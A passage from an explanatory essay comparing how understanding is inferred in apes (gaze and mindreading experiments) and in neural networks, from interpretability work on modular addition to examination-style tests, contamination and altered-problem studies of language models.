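If the barrier was opaque, the actor had missed the move and should search where he had last seen the object. If it was see-through, he knew that the object had gone and had no reason to search there. Because the object had been removed, an ape could not succeed simply by looking at where it really was. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked in anticipation at the box where the actor would mistakenly search. Both groups had seen the actor behave identically, so his behaviour could not explain the difference.

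The difference between the two groups excludes many of the rules a sceptic might have proposed. A rule about how people behave near a barrier that looks like this one would have produced the same result in both groups, and so would a tendency to look at the box where the object had first been. The experiment is weaker evidence that a single understanding produces many different responses in apes, because it measured only where they looked. The apes also had nothing to lose by looking, whereas a chimpanzee competing for food has to act on its prediction.

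Other species have given different results. In the 2016 study, ravens first learned to look through a peephole themselves. Later, when they heard another raven next door, they guarded their hidden food if the peephole was open but not if it was closed. They could not see the other bird, so they had no gaze to follow. Dogs did not pass a comparable test. According to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024), what the dogs had learned about the barriers did not affect how they judged what someone else could see. Not every social animal, then, passes this kind of test.

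More recent work has extended the method to other mental states. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (2025) uses virtual rivals to test whether chimpanzees take account of what a competitor likes. Unlike with a live rival, the experimenter can control a virtual rival's every movement and so exclude accidental signals of the kind that Hans used. But the logical problem arises here too, because a chimpanzee that has seen a rival take a particular food may attribute a preference to the rival, or may simply expect it to take that food again.

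### What a sceptic can still say about the goggles

The best sceptical reply to Kano and colleagues relies on the broad rule about lines of gaze. When an ape looks at the barrier from close up, it learns whether things behind the barrier stay visible. It can then treat the barrier as one that does or does not interrupt a line of gaze. If the ape already expects people to search for an object at the last place to which they had an open line of gaze, it will make the right prediction without thinking of the actor as seeing or believing anything.

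Anyone who makes this reply concedes a good deal, because the ape must then apply what it learned from its own point of view to somebody else's, with an object it has never seen anyone use. Whatever one calls that ability, it is not a list of responses to familiar stimuli, so the goggles test is much better evidence against a rigid repertoire than for a concept of seeing.

Robert Lurz and Carla Krachun tried to design experiments that would show whether apes read minds or merely track lines of gaze. They argued that an ape that merely tracks gaze can use only facts about where things are and which way others are facing. An ape that reads minds can also take account of how a thing looks to someone, even when it looks different from how it is. An experimenter could, for example, use a lens to make a small grape look large to a competitor and test whether the ape expects him to choose it. Critics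 answer that the ape could again use a rule, this time one that connects the observable arrangement of grapes and lenses with what competitors do.

Halina thinks psychologists should stop trying to design an experiment that no sceptic could explain away. In *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (Halina, 2015), she argues that the logical problem is a version of an old puzzle about science, the theoretician's dilemma. Scientists introduce things they cannot observe, such as electrons, to connect one set of observations with another. If the connections hold, it seems that scientists could state them directly, without mentioning electrons, and if they do not hold, the electrons are no use, so electrons appear unnecessary either way.

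Philosophers call it underdetermination when more than one theory fits all the available evidence. Few people reject electrons for this reason, and Halina sees no better reason to reject mindreading in apes. The same argument would count against mindreading in human infants, and against thinking that other adults understand seeing. In Halina's view, psychologists deal with underdetermination in the ordinary way, by testing whether animals detect a mental state in many different circumstances that share no single observable feature.

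Halina is right that the mere possibility of some unspecified set of rules is not evidence against mindreading. If it were, no experiment could support a claim about an inner process. But her reply is weaker against a specific rival theory. The sceptical theory that chimpanzees track lines of gaze has its own intermediate state and explains most of the same results. The comparison with electrons also supports ape mindreading less than it might seem to, because physicists can measure electrons in many independent ways, while the evidence about apes comes from a modest number of experiments with small samples and some conflicting results.

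The two theories differ less as the evidence accumulates. To explain the existing results, the sceptic's rule has to cover transparent barriers, rivals that were absent earlier, and objects that the ape knows only from its own experience. It might later have to cover darkness, distraction and misleading appearances. A rule that handled all of these would do nearly everything that an understanding of seeing does, and it would be a general competence by any behavioural standard. Sceptics could still dispute whether the ape represents the other animal as having its own point of view, but the ape's choices between pieces of food are unlikely to settle that.

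## A small neural network that learns addition with wrap-around

Researchers can check what they infer from a small artificial neural network's behaviour by reading every number inside it, whereas nobody can read from an ape's brain whether it understands seeing. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

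The best-studied case is addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and a total of 113 or more wraps round to the beginning, as 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. For example, 100 + 50 makes 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, few enough for a tester to try them all.

### A long delay before success on new pairs

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. They picked some entries at random for training and kept the rest for a held-out test, whose items come from the same source as the training items but are never used in training. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7.

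Power and colleagues' most dramatic example was division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. Its score on the held-out entries barely improved for 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. They called this late success "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a researcher discovered it by going on holiday without stopping a training run. Grokking did not happen with every operation. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised their training entries, even when these made up 95% of the table.

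In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer to do addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830, and tested it on the remaining pairs, about 8,939. The network soon scored perfectly on the training pairs but did badly on the held-out pairs until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times. Its held-out score then rose to nearly 100%.

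### What a table would score

A table of the training pairs has no entry for a held-out pair, so any answer for that pair would be a guess. Each number from 0 to 112 is the right answer for 113 of the 12,769 pairs, so a guess would be right about once in 113 times, or for about 79 of the 8,939 held-out pairs.

A slightly better table would ignore the order of the numbers and answer 50 + 100 if it had an entry for 100 + 50. With 30% of the pairs in training, this would raise its held-out score to about 30%. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in a real network. While it was still memorising, it got its training pairs right when they were reversed but failed on pairs that were new in both orders. A stricter held-out test would keep both orders of each test pair out of training. Even on the ordinary test, though, neither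 table could score anywhere near 100%.

Nanda's network is large enough to store a table of all the answers, unlike Block's table of conversations, which would not fit in the universe. The 12,769 answers would take up about 11 kilobytes, and the network has more than 200,000 weights. We can reject a table because the network also gets the held-out pairs right, and training never supplied those answers. If Nanda and colleagues had trained it on every pair, the same perfect score would have been poor evidence of anything but memory.

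A good held-out score does not show that a network has stopped memorising. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replaced the answers to a tenth of their training pairs with random numbers and varied the weight decay, which continually pushes the weights towards zero during training.

| Weight decay | Held-out pairs | Pairs with random answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | None right | Network reproduced the random answers |
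| Small | Nearly all right | Network reproduced the random answers |
| Five times as much | Nearly all right | Network no longer reproduced the random answers |

The last two networks would look the same on a held-out test, although one had memorised hundreds or more exceptions to the rule, depending on the size of the table. A tester could tell them apart only by going back to the training pairs and knowing which answers were wrong.

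### Numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how their network adds. The method can be pictured as a circle with 113 evenly spaced positions, where each number n sits n positions from the start. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the start, so the wrap-around doesn't need a separate rule.

The network uses five such circles. Increasing a number by 1 moves it 14 positions round the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions round the others. For a circle with step k, let w = 2πk/113, the angle for an increase of 1. The network's first layer converts the two numbers, a and b, into the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb. The next layers combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:

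- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last layer then gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This score is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network adds up the scores from the five circles and outputs the answer with the highest total.

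One example is 100 + 50. On the first circle, 100 is at position 14 × 100 = 1,400, which is 12 full turns and 44 positions. In the same way, 50 is at position 22. The two positions add up to 66, which is the position of 37, the right answer. The table shows the same calculation for all five circles, with the scores of the right answer and two wrong ones.

| Step | Position of 100 | Position of 50 | Sum | Score of 37 | Score of 45 | Score of 53 |
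|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 22 | 66 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 110 | 55 | 52 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 32 | 16 | 48 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 19 | 66 | 85 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | | | | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

On the first circle, 45 is right next to 37 and scores 0.998, so a network with only this circle could easily confuse them. The other circles separate them. If all five count equally, no wrong answer gets a higher total than 53 does. (In the trained network, some circles count for more than others.)

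### Testing the explanation

A pattern in a network's weights can have nothing to do with how the network produces its answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore altered the network to test whether its answers depended on the circles, much as Pfungst altered what the horse Hans could see.

When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, its error fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. In one layer, 433 of the 512 units closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing the output of all 433 with the formula did not change the network's accuracy.

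They then used the same measurements to follow the network through training. For the first 1,400 passes through the training set, it memorised the answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied more and more on the circles, but its held-out score stayed poor. The score jumped only after that, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. For thousands of passes, then, the network was developing a general method that the held-out score did not reveal. Its competence exceeded its performance, as it did in the rats that knew what pressing produced but did not use this knowledge.

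### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock, because people read a clock by adding angles. The paper reports that some networks trained on addition modulo 59 got perfect scores by another method, which it calls the Pizza.

The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all make 4 o'clock, and the halfway point of each pair is on the line through 2 and 8. Each answer has its own line, so a network can find the answer from the line the halfway point is on. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 5 and 11, because their halfway point is the centre of the clock, which is on every line.

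A network can make up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left their Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of all pairs right. With three circles, it got 91.4% and their Clock network got 100%.

Someone who saw only the answers of the two complete networks could not have told them apart. But the networks also produce a score for each possible answer. In the Pizza network, the right answer's score depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were, while in the Clock network it hardly did. A tester who recorded these scores could therefore have detected a difference without looking inside the networks.

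Other networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect held-out scores arranged the numbers in circles closely enough to meet Zhong and colleagues' criterion. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

Later work has cast doubt on the contrast between Clock and Pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one abstract method. They say each unit responds to a group of numbers that are close together on some circle, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined both kinds of network from Zhong's experiments, including trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and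 hundreds of new ones. Both kinds combined the numbers in the Pizza way. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

If they are right, Nanda and colleagues identified the circles correctly but were partly wrong about how the network combines them, even though their explanation had passed several demanding tests. Zhong's broader point still holds in a weaker form, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks given the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, kept the two angles separate in their first layer. They count this as part of the same family, so whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how detailed the description is.

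*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar trigonometry in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. Wang and colleagues use the statistics of the training pairs to explain why training favours single frequencies.

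He and colleagues worked out how simple two-layer networks combine the frequencies. They proved that, under idealised conditions, the strongest wrong answers are twice the first number and twice the second, each beating the remaining answers by half as much as the right answer does. For 100 + 50, these would be 87 and 100. This result predicts which mistakes such a network is most likely to make if it is damaged, which a list of correct answers would not reveal.

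### What inspection adds

A high held-out score is strong evidence that the network can add any pair in the table, but it does not show how the network adds them. Knowing how helps to predict what it will do outside the table. Nanda's network has no symbol for 113, and its circles have exactly 113 positions, so it would need new weights to add modulo 127. A person who understands wrap-around could switch immediately. The network's competence is general across pairs of numbers but rigid in where it wraps around, and no test within the table could reveal that rigidity.

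Inspecting a network's inner workings can also leave several explanations possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical tasks, such as returning 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were so small that the researchers could check every candidate explanation. They found many different parts of a network that could each do the whole task alone, and incompatible algorithms that all matched the network's inner workings perfectly by the field's usual tests. Sceptics raise the same kind of problem about apes, although inspection does rule out many explanations that behavioural tests cannot.

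Large models are even harder to inspect. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one small network trained on one task. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as helices, which combine circles with a line, and add them by the Clock method. This is encouraging because nobody trained these models specifically on addition. But the Clock explanation has already been questioned in much simpler networks, so it needs checking here too.

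A large model may also have several ways of doing the same task. Beckmann and Queloz think that language models, unlike Block's machine, have some compact general mechanisms, but that these work alongside memorised text and crude rules of thumb. Finding a general method for addition in a model would therefore not show that the model used it for a particular sum. To find out, researchers would have to disable the method and see whether the answer changed. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still list incomplete explanations and the difficulty of scaling up among the field's open problems, and warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence.

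## Language models given examinations written for people

Large language models are hard to inspect, so people usually judge them by examinations. Developers take many of the questions from tests written for people, including school and medical examinations. When a student does well on one of these, her teachers reasonably conclude that she understands the subject. Whether a model's good result supports the same conclusion depends on why examinations work for people.

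### Why a few questions are enough for a person

An examination covers only a tiny fraction of what one could ask about a subject. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* that people ask about understanding because competence takes so long to observe directly. To see whether a mechanic is reliable, you would have to watch her repair many cars, most of them with ordinary faults. It is quicker to ask her what happens to an engine when its thermostat sticks. A driver who has only learned to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red could not answer. Someone who can explain how the coolant circulates can probably also deal with a fault she has never met.

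Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why so few questions are needed. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless conceivable ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a single question can reveal the mistake.

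### Keystone sets

Mancoridis and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might or might not be a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not. One interpretation, c, is correct. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

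if f is in H, and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c.

A person who judges every text in S correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation of the whole concept.

If H contains m interpretations, a keystone set needs at most m − 1 texts, because the examiner can pick, for each wrong interpretation, one text on which it disagrees with c. Without a limit on the possible interpretations, a short test could not rule out all the wrong ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort 100 poems into haikus and others, and ten right answers still leave 2⁹⁰ of them, only one of which is correct. Knowing which mistakes people make gives the examiner such a limit, as knowing the maximum number of states did for the tester of the turnstile.

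Suppose that people either know the correct rule or believe in the 5-8-5 rule, and that some machine applies the correct rule except when a poem mentions a train.

| Poem | Correct answer | Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Machine with the train exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-8-5, about a frog | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| 5-7-5, about a frog | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |
| 5-7-5, about a train | Haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |

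Any one of these three poems is a keystone set for people, because a person with the mistaken rule gets all three wrong. The machine gets both frog poems right, so only the train poem would expose its mistake. An examiner who knows only about human mistakes has no reason to choose that poem over the others.

The train exception is invented, but real models have had similarly strange weaknesses. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same.

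Mancoridis and colleagues call it "potemkin understanding" when a model passes a keystone set without having the correct interpretation. The term refers to the sham villages that the Russian minister Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if models can have exactly the same interpretations as people. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the test would still work if models had only some of the human misunderstandings and none of their own.

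Even an invalid keystone set can predict how a model will do on similar questions. A model that gets 95% of a random sample of examination questions right should get about 95% of other questions from the same source right, for the same reason that the 3/n rule works. But it follows that the model can use the concept outside examinations only if models misunderstand things as people do.

### Defining a concept and using it

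To look for potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a concept's definition as its keystone set, assuming that anyone who can clearly define a haiku, for example, understands what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. The models got 211 of the 224 definitions right (94.2%). The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

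| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Say whether two words form a near-rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generating | Invent a game in which one player has a strategy that is always best | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification figure is on a different scale from the other two. Guessing at a yes-or-no question produces 50% wrong answers, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean chance. Classifying therefore looks like the hardest task in their results, but the models made the fewest mistakes on it. (In the conference version of the paper, Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall classification figure as 0.44, but the figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

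In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a poem whose first line ended in "out" and whose third line was missing its last word. GPT-4o filled in "soft". Asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

Because a definition alone may be too easy a test, Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated longer keystone sets, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed were only modestly better at classifying ten more examples.

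However, some of the failures may have had little to do with misunderstanding. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to generate an example from game theory. One task was to fill in a three-by-three table of payoffs, sometimes without repeating any number, so that it had a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A student who understood Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong on a first attempt.

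The psychological examples have a different problem. They are posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the "right" answer is the majority opinion of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, misclassified 41% of these examples but only about 9% of those from game theory, where the answers follow from mathematics. Some of its apparent mistakes about psychology may have been reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

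### Models that disagree with themselves

GPT-4o's answers about rhyme were inconsistent as well as wrong. The researchers measured this kind of inconsistency separately by asking nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asking each model in a new query whether its own text was an example. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time, which the researchers doubled to give a score of 0.22. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

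This result is hard to reconcile with the formal framework, which represents a model's grasp of a concept as one fixed function. If a model writes a text as a haiku but judges that the same text isn't one, it has no single interpretation of the concept for a tester to discover.

The researchers also devised an automated procedure for any subject. Whenever a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice examination in many subjects, they had it write five more questions about the same concept, answer them and grade its own answers. They also had it write and grade slightly wrong answers, in case it approved of everything. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling.

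In one case, Claude correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they were third cousins. When grading this answer, Claude marked it wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound because a model can also make a mistake and then approve of it. Every unexpected grade involves a mistake somewhere, but the mistake need not be a misunderstanding of the concept. The model may have written an ambiguous question, or failed to put an error into an answer that was supposed to contain one.

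The models also rank very differently on the two measures. Gemini-2.0 usually recognised its own examples, with an inconsistency score of 0.09, but had the worst score for grading its answers, 0.86. Claude-3.5 had the second-worst score for inconsistency, 0.61, and the best for grading, 0.36. If both measures showed how well a model understands concepts, their rankings would probably agree more closely.

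### Do people define things they cannot apply?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tests to any people. They assert that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and they print some examples to support this. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions that they cannot apply. (The post also complains that doubling makes the numbers look worse. But it halves all three failure rates to correct for this, although the researchers had doubled only the one for classifying.)

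The lack of a human comparison is a serious weakness. If some students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality but cannot recognise an example, the definition is not a keystone set for students. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this when they say that we may not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we see her apply it a few times.

Their results are good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use a concept. They do not show that it is a better guide for people. To find out, someone would have to give people the same tasks and calculate the error rate among those who had defined each concept correctly. Most people who can define a haiku can presumably count its syllables, but it is less obvious that everyone who can define anacoluthon (a sudden break in the grammar of a sentence, for effect) could write a good one.

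In one study, models' mistakes overlapped with students' mistakes, but far from completely. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave models 3,202 multiple-choice questions for which they had real students' answers, each with three wrong options. When a model answered wrongly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. The overlap may be smaller in ordinary use, because question-writers choose wrong options that they expect to tempt students, which leaves a model no way to show a misunderstanding that no student has ever had.

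A fair comparison also requires similar conditions for people and models. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes experiments with sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", in which "holds" has to agree with "man". Early models did worse than chance on sentences like this, and people did better. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and the models had not. When he gave two newer models two example sentences, both did at least as well as people. The newer models may have been better anyway, but they improved further with eight examples, so the instructions mattered.

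In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann suggest why giving a correct definition might be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. When people understand something, they can usually do it, explain it and spot mistakes in it. In a language model, these abilities may depend on separate mechanisms. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated that the answer was near 92 while another worked out that it ended in 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

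Queloz and Beckmann therefore think "potemkin" is the wrong word for the rhyme example, since GPT-4o could explain the scheme and recognise its error. We cannot tell from its answers whether it lacked a mechanism for applying the scheme or had one that something else overrode. They cite an experiment on balancing brackets in which language models failed almost completely until researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms inside them, which raised accuracy to nearly 100%. The models' failures had concealed a competence, as had those of the rats that stopped pressing for spoiled food once researchers switched off part of their brains. This is a good reason not to infer from failure that an ability is absent, but a model that has the ability may still fail to write a poem that rhymes.

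Much stronger models have since replaced those that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, and no one appears to have published a rerun on the models of 2026. The failure rates should not be read as estimates for current models. In 2025, reasoning before answering did not remove the problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did about as badly as the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 at generating examples, and worse at editing them. Van Duijn and colleagues report that newer reasoning models do much better on tasks like decoding, but that their accuracy still depends on how likely the right answer is as a piece of text.

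### Examination questions in the training data

An examiner normally also assumes that the candidates have not already seen the questions. This is hard to guarantee for language models, because developers train them on so much text. In early 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks in which a model has to fix a real fault in open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks.

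OpenAI also checked 27.6% of the tasks, a subset that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tasks did not give a programmer enough information to pass, but a model that had seen the original fix could pass anyway. Success on such a task should make a tester suspect that the model had seen the fix, just as von Osten should have been suspicious when no question was too hard for Hans.

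Developers try to remove examination questions from training data, mostly by searching for matching strings of text. This would miss what Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call semantic duplicates, which are differently worded items that would teach a model how to solve a test question. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, they searched for these duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything they train it on. They searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the much larger collection of text from the first stage.

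Researchers found semantic duplicates in Olmo's training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of the problems in CodeForces, which come from programming competitions. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed that error. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates. All the filters together removed about 11% of those for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

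Some duplicates between a test and a model's training data are standard exercises rather than leaks. One MBPP exercise, for example, is to flatten a nested list, which means turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain one. A student could learn this from a textbook without cheating. Such duplicates do little harm if the examiner only wants to know whether a model can write routine functions, but they matter if the examiner wants to conclude that it can solve problems unlike those it has practised.

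Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its score rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half they had held back. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, scores on the held-back questions still rose by 10 or 11 points. Training on texts that only resembled the questions made almost no difference.

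The improvement mostly did not carry over to related examinations, although the comparison for MuSR was weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test. The researchers call this shallow generalisation. It is a problem for anyone who relies on held-out tests, which are meant to reveal memorisation. The model had not memorised the held-back questions, but what it had learned apparently helped with little beyond that examination.

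Psychological tests can also overstate a model's competence if its training data included the test items. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes research in which GPT-4 did as well as people on published stories about mistaken beliefs, which its training data probably included. On a newly written set, it scored about ten percentage points below people, though the new items may also have been harder.

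Definitions are especially likely to appear in a model's training data. For the classification task, Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training had ended. They could not do the same for the definition of a haiku, which appears many times in any large collection of English text. A model can therefore define a haiku correctly by reproducing text it was trained on, whether or not it can count the syllables in a new poem.

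## Language models given altered and new problems

A model can reproduce an answer from its training text, but not the answer to a question that somebody has just changed. Testers therefore alter problems that models already solve, to test whether the competence transfers to the altered versions. Some alterations, such as renaming a character, should not affect the solution. Others should change the answer, so a model that responds only to the familiar parts of the question will give the old, wrong answer.

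Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) cite an old riddle in *Deflating Deflationism*. A car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models still gave this answer when people rewrote the story to say that the mother had died in the crash, or to stress that the surgeon was a man.

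### School problems with new numbers

In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, a test based on a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each one with 50 different combinations of names and numbers. They then tested more than twenty models on the new versions. Nearly all scored lower than on the originals, with drops ranging from 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o to 9.2 for a small model from Mistral.

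Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that most of these losses were no larger than chance would produce. A model that gets 80% of such problems right in the long run can easily score from 72% to 88% on a given set of 100. The numbers in the new problems also tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. Nearly all the models lost points, but that could also be due to chance, because they were all tested on the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be easy, every model would do worse on the new ones.

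The study's stronger evidence comes from problems with added remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are rather small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this reduced GPT-4o's score from 95% to 63%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 95% to 77%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns, not reasoning. However, they did not test people on the altered problems, and a student might also assume that an examiner had a reason for mentioning the small kiwis.

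Models have improved a great deal since then. By 2026 even small models failed so rarely on altered arithmetic problems that Kim and colleagues needed very large samples to measure the failure rate. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions that includes many such tricks, nine people averaged 83.7%. Its compilers once reported that people did better than every model, including Claude Fable with 81.9%, but they have since crossed out that statement.

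### Puzzles with more pieces

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues made puzzles larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

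Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning at length, solved most of the small versions but almost none with ten discs. It did no better when the researchers included the solution method in the prompt. As the puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to solve such problems.

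But we would also expect a sudden collapse from a system that knows the method and occasionally slips. If each move is right with probability p, and slips are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

| Discs | Fewest moves | Chance of a perfect solution if 99.9% of moves are right | If 99.99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
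| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero | 4% |

Alex Lawsen raised two other objections. Listing every move for 15 discs would have taken more text than the models were allowed to produce. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the moves, models wrote correct programs. Lawsen also noticed that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, had no solution, and that the researchers had marked models as failing them.

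These objections do not explain everything. The moves for ten discs would have fitted within the limit. Claude also made about 100 correct moves in a large Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but went wrong after about four moves in a River Crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. If occasional slips were the only problem, the shorter puzzle should have been easier. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen far more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training. This comparison is their best evidence that success depended on familiarity.

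Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs in 1,048,575 moves without an error. They asked for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer had come up clearly more often than the others. So language models can carry out very long procedures if something corrects their errors. But they had supplied the model with the method and divided the work into steps, so the result does not show that the model could have found the solution itself.

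### Easy questions and consistent answers

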